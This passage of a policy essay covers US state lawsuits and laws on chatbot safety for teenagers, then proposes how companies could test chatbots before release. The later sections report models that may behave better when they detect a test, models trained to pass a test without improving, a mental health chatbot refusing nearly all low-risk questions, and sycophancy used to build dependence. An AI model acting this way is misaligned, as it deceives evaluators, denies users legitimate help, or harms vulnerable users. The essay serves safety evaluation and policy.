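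State attorneys general have been more aggressive. Kentucky reportedly filed the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it is trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has driven users to suicide and contributed to mass shootings.

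Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of saying ChatGPT was safe when it was not. For example, the states object to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and say OpenAI rushed from one model to the next without enough testing. They also accuse it of using sycophancy to build dependence and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

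The states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), but those limits have little to do with how chatbots treat teenagers.

OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It cited parental controls, break reminders and protections in the model itself, and said no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". ChatGPT does have protections that many companion apps lack. But Common Sense Media's testers received no alerts on their new accounts, so the states may argue that OpenAI has overstated how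 well some of its protections work.

In a suit over false safety claims, the states generally need to show that OpenAI misled consumers, which is easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Such suits can also encourage testing, because the Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they advertise them. A company that calls its chatbot safe for teenagers should already have evidence that it is. But it could avoid some of this liability by making weaker claims about the same product.

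### Objections and replies

New York's ban may be vulnerable under the First Amendment because it restricts what a chatbot can say. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It has been more willing to accept restrictions on sexual material, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. A court could therefore let New York ban chatbots from having sexual conversations with children but not from flattering them. Time limits, helpline links and risk assessments should be easier to defend, because they have less to do with the ideas a chatbot expresses.

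Some of New York's terms are also vague. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot might reasonably praise a 14-year-old's poem to encourage the child, but the state might call that flattery. California restricts only praise that is "disproportionate to the context", which is still vague but leaves more room for encouragement.

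Privacy objections are mainly to age checks. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls age verification an ineffective approach borrowed from social media, and prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. California's age brackets reveal much less than a passport, and New York requires companies to delete age data after the check. But California's rule on keeping conversations about serious self-harm creates a new risk, because a leak would expose extremely sensitive records, though the same records may help a grieving family learn what happened.

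According to a California State Assembly analysis, the American Innovators Network argued that the cost of SB 1119 would burden start-ups disproportionately. If an assessment cost $200,000, it would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earned $2 million a year, but only 0.001% of the revenue of one that earned $20 billion. The exemption from audits helps small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a companion app that earns little can have many teenage users. An exemption based on the number of children using a service would fit the risk better.

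Companies that operate nationwide also worry about having to follow different rules in every state. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, but MultiState sees much in common among the laws that passed. A company can often follow the strictest rule everywhere, though this gives a few large states great influence over the rest of the country.

Strict rules could also deprive teenagers of useful help. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State said the bill, as drafted in May, would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. In California, if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, the two-hour limit covers homework as well as personal conversations. A parent can extend the limit, but a teenager whose parent has not linked an account cannot.

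Supporters can reply that two hours a day is plenty for most teenagers, and that SB 1119 explicitly lets chatbots give children information about abuse and bullying. OpenAI supported the law, saying it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools. But the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego argued that a closely related California bill did not go far enough.

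## What adequate testing before release would involve

California's SB 1119 will let each company choose its own tests for a new companion chatbot and decide what counts as a good result. Most parts of a stricter procedure already exist, some in the rules for medical devices and some in tests that researchers published in 2026. No company has publicly shown that it uses all of them.

### Listing users and hazards

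Makers of medical devices follow the international standard ISO 14971, which defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The maker starts from the device's intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, lists the ways the device could hurt someone, and estimates each risk. If a risk is too high, the maker changes the design where it can, then adds protective measures, and uses warnings for any risk that remains. The maker keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

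The foreseeable users of a chatbot include children who gave a false age and people who came for something else. Tech Policy Press describes interviews with nine people who had fallen into delusions while talking to chatbots, more than half of whom had first used them for practical tasks such as work. The hazards include a chatbot giving dangerous information, encouraging secrecy or dependence, and agreeing with a user's despair. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes more than 800 measures of psychological, physical and social effects, which a company could use as a checklist.

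A company could also follow the order of remedies in ISO 14971, which puts safer design first and warnings last. If it were worried about romantic attachment, it would first stop its characters from courting minors, and it would treat a reminder that the chatbot is a machine as one of the weakest measures.

Guidance in the standard divides the probability of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then injures someone. Suppose that each year 1 in 500 teenage users has a conversation in which the chatbot discourages them from telling anyone about suicidal thoughts, and 1 in 1,000 of those users comes to serious harm as a result. A service with 10 million teenage users would seriously harm 20 of them a year. Tests can help estimate how often such conversations happen, but nobody knows how often they lead to serious harm. Under the standard, a maker that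 can't estimate the probability of a harm must instead consider its possible consequences, which here include a child's death.

Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, met in November 2025 to consider generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines these as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Yet ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports concerns that apply equally to ChatGPT, including the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts and the effects of long-term use.

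The FDA does not regulate most AI mental health tools, according to *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* (Becker's Behavioral Health). A company that never describes its chatbot as a treatment can probably stay outside the device rules, but it can use the same method voluntarily.

### Writing the scenarios

*SAFE-Teen*, by Mock and colleagues, offers a good model for writing test scenarios. Clinicians filled in a form with the teenager's age, history, sources of support and reason for using the chatbot. They wrote an opening message, listed facts the teenager might reveal later and said whether the case came from practice or was invented. At least one other clinician then checked whether the age, wording and level of risk sounded realistic.

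But clinicians mostly meet teenagers who have reached care, and a teenager who confides only in a chatbot may be different. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that participants in a March 2026 workshop strongly agreed that people with experience of the problem, such as at-risk adolescents, should help design solutions. With proper consent and support, young people could correct a simulated teenager's language and suggest situations that the clinicians had missed.

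A company also needs to test for combinations of problems it has not yet seen in a lawsuit. For their audit, Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from the conversation to create 30 simulated users. Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users with psychosis or mania, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

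Some test scenarios should begin with an ordinary task. The non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It found that newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped with tasks such as suicide-related creative writing when the user's distress should have been apparent (Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026)). Mpathic, a company, built a test for eating disorders in which some users presented their symptoms as dieting or fitness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that every chatbot did worse on this test than on suicide.

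The scenarios should also cover every language in which the company sells the product. *EMPATH* (2026), a test in Mexican Spanish, notes that crisis services, idioms and indirect expressions of distress differ from those in English, so translating an English script is not enough.

### Simulating weeks of use

The best-documented open test is VERA-MH, which Spring Health, a mental health company, developed with clinicians and suicide prevention experts. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model plays 100 invented people, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and ten at no risk. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. The simulated users can leave if a conversation stops being useful, and many did so in apparent frustration.

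VERA-MH covers only adults, and Spring Health says that young people need a separate evaluation. Each test conversation also starts with no memory of earlier ones. The test covers only the chatbot's text, so it would not detect a parental alert that failed to arrive. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found a similar limitation in recent mental health tests, which examined models directly, without the system prompts and engagement goals of real companion products.

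A company can test its finished product with the memory, filters and alerts switched on. It could give a simulated 15-year-old a month-long diary that included an exam, a quarrel and several sleepless nights. Testers could run the month in hours by moving the product's clock forward. On day 20 they could copy the account, switch off memory in one copy and compare what happened next in each, much as Mock and colleagues copied conversations to compare a teenager's possible replies. Some simulated users should talk to the chatbot for as many hours a day as Adam Raine allegedly did.

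Long conversations take a lot of computing to test because the model processes the whole conversation again before each reply. A conversation ten times as long can need up to a hundred times as much processing, although companies can reuse some of the work. A sensible programme would therefore use tens of thousands of short conversations to look for rare failures, and perhaps a thousand very long ones to look for gradual decline. The start-up apgard planned to release a test by the end of 2026 of how models handle young people's warning signs over time.

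### Scoring the conversations

In VERA-MH, a second language model judges whether the chatbot detected a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and stayed within the limits of an AI. It answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with those about the most serious failures. The answers determine whether the chatbot's conduct in each area was best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful. Developers can also use the answers to see what went wrong.

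In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier version of this scoring on 90 conversations, each rated by three clinicians. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 out of a possible 1, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed far less, although that study measured agreement differently.

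The narrower questions in VERA-MH probably explain much of the difference, because they leave less to personal judgement. The raters had also trained together and all worked for Spring Health. Their agreement shows that clinicians can apply the scoring guide consistently, but the guide could still be wrong. If it left out a kind of harm, every rater would miss it. A company could ask outside clinicians with different approaches to review some conversations without the guide. It could also report how many replies at least one clinician considered dangerous, so that the majority's figure did not hide a serious objection.

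A model's saved reasoning can help explain its failures. At the start of the *SAFE-Teen* conversations, the reasoning identified a warning sign as a safety concern in 69% of cases, but in 30% it mentioned the sign without connecting it to a risk. A developer who saw this result would know that more helpline numbers were unlikely to solve the problem.

### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a chatbot fails in a proportion p of conversations, and testers run n independent conversations. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. If they do see none, they can rule out with 95% confidence any failure rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

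(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 conversations with no failures, testers can say that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000.

Existing tests are too small to support such a claim. A standard VERA-MH run has 200 conversations, so even a perfect result could not rule out a failure rate of 1.5%. *SAFE-Teen* had about 900 conversations for each chatbot under each type of system prompt, enough to show a rate below roughly 1 in 300.

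A test that allows no failures also blocks many good models. The table gives the number of conversations needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 if testers allow some failures, and the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000 would pass. The costs assume $1.10 per conversation, based on Belli and colleagues' estimate of $220 for a full run.

| Failures allowed | Conversations | Chance that the safer model passes | Cost |
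|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 37% | $33,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 53% | $52,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 | 86% | $116,000 |

A company should choose a row before testing begins. If it tested ten versions that each failed in exactly 1 in 10,000 conversations, and required each to complete 30,000 conversations without a failure, each version would have a 5% chance of passing. There would be a 40% chance that at least one passed, and the company might release that one.

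Even a chatbot that passes an honest test could still fail many people if the service is large. If each of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's 2025 estimate had one conversation about suicide, and the chatbot failed in 1 in 10,000 of these conversations, it would fail 120 people a week, or more than 6,000 a year. To show that it failed fewer than one person a week, the company would need about 3.6 million test conversations without a failure, which would cost roughly $4 million.

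Running more conversations does not help much if they all involve the same few simulated users. Suppose a chatbot nearly always fails one kind of person, who makes up 1 in 1,000 of those at risk. A random sample of 100 at-risk people would have a 90% chance of including no one of that kind, in which case even 300 conversations with each person would not reveal the problem. The simulated users in VERA-MH are also not a random sample of real users, so the formula does not cover people unlike them.

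Scoring errors weaken the result further. If the judge misses one failure in five, 30,000 apparently safe conversations show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 8,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, clinicians have 300 to check, which takes about 50 hours at ten minutes each.

### Setting a limit that blocks release

No chatbot in *SAFE-Teen* came close to a perfect score. The lowest overall failure rate was 7.5%, for Muse Spark 1.3 with the teen prompt. A limit of 1 in 10,000 for every kind of failure would therefore keep every chatbot off the market. A company could set different limits according to the seriousness of the failure, for example:

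- The chatbot encourages suicide, gives dangerous information or advises a child to hide a danger from adults: fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations.
- It ignores a clear statement of suicidal intent: fewer than 1 in 1,000.
- It misses veiled signs of risk: no more often than the best version the company has released.
- It treats a harmless conversation as a crisis: fewer than 1 in 50.

These figures are only illustrations, and clinicians, families and regulators should have a say in the real ones. Limits on the failure rate per conversation can understate the danger to heavy users. If a chatbot fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a teenager who has 30 conversations a month has about a 1 in 330 chance of experiencing a failure in that time. The company should therefore also limit the risk of failure over a month of heavy use.

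The people responsible for the launch date should not be able to change the limits after seeing the results. If an executive wants to release a model that failed, the company could require a written reason and send it to the regulator. Finding a problem does not always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Thinking despite a weakness its own tests had found.

### Staged release, monitoring and retesting

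A model that passes can go first to a small share of users while the rest keep the old version. If ChatGPT has a billion weekly users and OpenAI's 2025 estimate still holds, a 1% release would include about 15,000 suicidal users a week. A failure that affected 1 in 1,000 of them would produce about 15 cases in the first week. OpenAI would need to search for these cases and be able to restore the old version within hours. It could start with adults, although their conversations might not reveal problems specific to teenagers.

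Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has published a detailed example of monitoring. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a language model searched 20,000 real conversations for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations it flagged that Ash's own risk detector had missed. They found three cases in which someone who mentioned self-harm received no crisis resources, and none in which a user at risk of suicide went without them.

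Those three misses amount to about 0.4% of the flagged conversations, with a 95% upper limit of about 1%. The true rate could be higher, because the psychologists never saw cases that both the language model and the risk detector had missed. They also checked only whether users received crisis resources and did not assess the quality of the rest of the conversation. Most of the researchers worked for Slingshot AI, and the users had agreed to share their data.

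The researchers emphasise that Ash did much worse on published tests than in real use. But those tests used deliberately dangerous questions and left out the separate risk detector, so the two results measure different things. A company needs to test for dangers before users encounter them and monitor real use for any the tests missed.

When monitoring finds a serious failure, the company should tell a regulator which version was involved, how many people the failure may have affected and what the company changed. Other developers could then add the case to their own tests. Participants in the March workshop also wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers, according to Saltz and Leibowicz.

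Any change to the model, system prompt, memory or filters can invalidate earlier test results. Common Sense Media found, for example, that some of ChatGPT's protections got worse with its new mode for teenagers. Testers need about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. They should also compare each new version with a fixed older one to catch gradual declines.

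### Whether test results predict real conversations

Simulated teenagers differ from real ones, and nobody knows by how much. Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study gave mixed ratings for realism. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers corrected this. Belli and colleagues warn that clinicians may be poor judges of realism, because people write to chatbots more directly than they talk in therapy.

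A company can improve its simulations by comparing them with real conversations from users who have agreed to this use. For example, it can check whether real teenagers write shorter messages than the simulated ones do. It can also give a new model the beginning of a real conversation, with identifying details removed, and score the model's next reply. It can't replay the rest in the same way, because the user's later messages were responses to the old chatbot.

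These weaknesses make passes less reliable than failures. If a chatbot advises a simulated 14-year-old to hide an injury from a parent, the company has learned that its product can do this, even if the simulated child's spelling was unrealistically good. A pass is much weaker evidence that the chatbot will be safe with real children.

A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Some models' saved reasoning includes remarks that a conversation may be a test, so testers can search for these remarks and check whether the model behaved unusually well in those conversations. Fourteen of the 18 chatbots in *SAFE-Teen* provide their reasoning or a summary of it. A model could still respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so testers should also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar conversations after release.

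Training a model on the test can produce the same false reassurance. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test, but not their results in separate audits. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas also improved their own conduct in the test, even though the test situation was very different. A company that trains its chatbot directly on 100 published scenarios about suicidal teenagers may teach it to handle those scenarios and little else.

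Test designers can make it harder for developers to train a chatbot on the test by generating new conversations for every run, as VERA-MH does. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to simulated therapy patients. But the characters in VERA-MH are public and fixed, so a developer could still train on them.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI tests, launched its general safety test, AILuminate, without giving developers advance access to the more than 24,000 prompts or to the model that scored the answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a badly written question. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring guide and some examples, keep the release scenarios secret and replace them regularly. If a model passes 99% of the public scenarios but only 92% of equally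 difficult secret ones, its developer has probably trained it too narrowly.

### Needless refusals, cost and delay

A company can meet a strict limit on dangerous replies by making its chatbot refuse almost everything. In the tests by Stamatis and colleagues, Ash never directly answered the suicide-related questions that clinicians rated high-risk, whereas GPT-5 directly answered about a third of them. But Ash also directly answered only about 5% of the very-low-risk questions, while GPT-5 answered all of them. A mental health app may have good reasons to redirect such questions, but a student writing an essay about suicide prevention would find Ash nearly useless.

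A chatbot that refuses to respond can also abandon a user in a crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study in which an open model became less likely to invite further conversation as the user gave more signs of suicidal thoughts. Testers should therefore count abandoning a user as a failure and include plenty of harmless conversations. The safety test in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), for chatbots used by children aged 7 to 11, includes a separate group of harmless questions for comparison.

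The computing cost is modest for a large company. Thirty thousand short conversations would cost about $33,000, and a thousand conversations ten times as long might cost up to $110,000. Clinicians, scenario writers and engineers would cost more than the computing, but the total could well stay below the $5 million in the earlier example of Judge Hand's formula. Testers can run thousands of conversations at the same time, so most of the delay would come from reviewing and fixing failures.

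A small company that builds a companion on another developer's model could rely partly on that developer's test results, but it would still have to test its own characters, system prompt and memory. Shared tests would reduce the cost. Even Ambrose, a critic of many of the state bills, supports industry standards.

### Who should run the tests and see the results

The company should test first, because it has the unfinished product and can fix the problems it finds. But participants in the March workshop, who included staff from AI companies, broadly agreed that it is not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own scoring guides. An outside organisation should therefore repeat the most important tests with secret scenarios before a large service releases a new model.

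Several organisations could do part of this work. AILuminate now has 59,624 prompts and has covered 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. But separate prompts can't show what happens over a month of use. In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It is mainly for businesses deciding whether an AI system is reliable enough to adopt.

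Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on methods for testing generative AI. Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, says the standard would make tests easier to reproduce and compare, and MLCommons is contributing to the draft. A standard for test methods would help outsiders check a company's testing, but regulators would still have to decide how many failures are too many.

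The Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media (2026) launched in May, is the closest thing to an independent tester for children's products. It plans to publish tests that developers can run themselves and to rate products as crash-test organisations rate cars. Its annual budget is $20 million, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026).

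Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though current employees of funders can't sit on its advisory board. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American crash-test organisation, gets its money from car insurers, which benefit when cars are safer. A compulsory fee on all large chatbot companies would give AI testers similar independence, because no company could withdraw its money after a bad rating.

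A regulator should see the full results, including transcripts of the worst failures and any decision to override a limit. The public needs less detail, but more than a single rating. A useful summary would give the version tested, the number and length of the conversations, the ages of the simulated users, and the number of failures of each kind. Independent researchers could see the secret scenarios under a confidentiality agreement.

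Two bills in Congress, the KIDS Act and the SAFE KIDS Act, would require ongoing risk assessments and annual independent child-safety audits, according to Vals AI. A company may release several models between audits, so auditors would need to examine both the current version and how the company tests each update. Records of those tests could also help a careful company defend itself in court.
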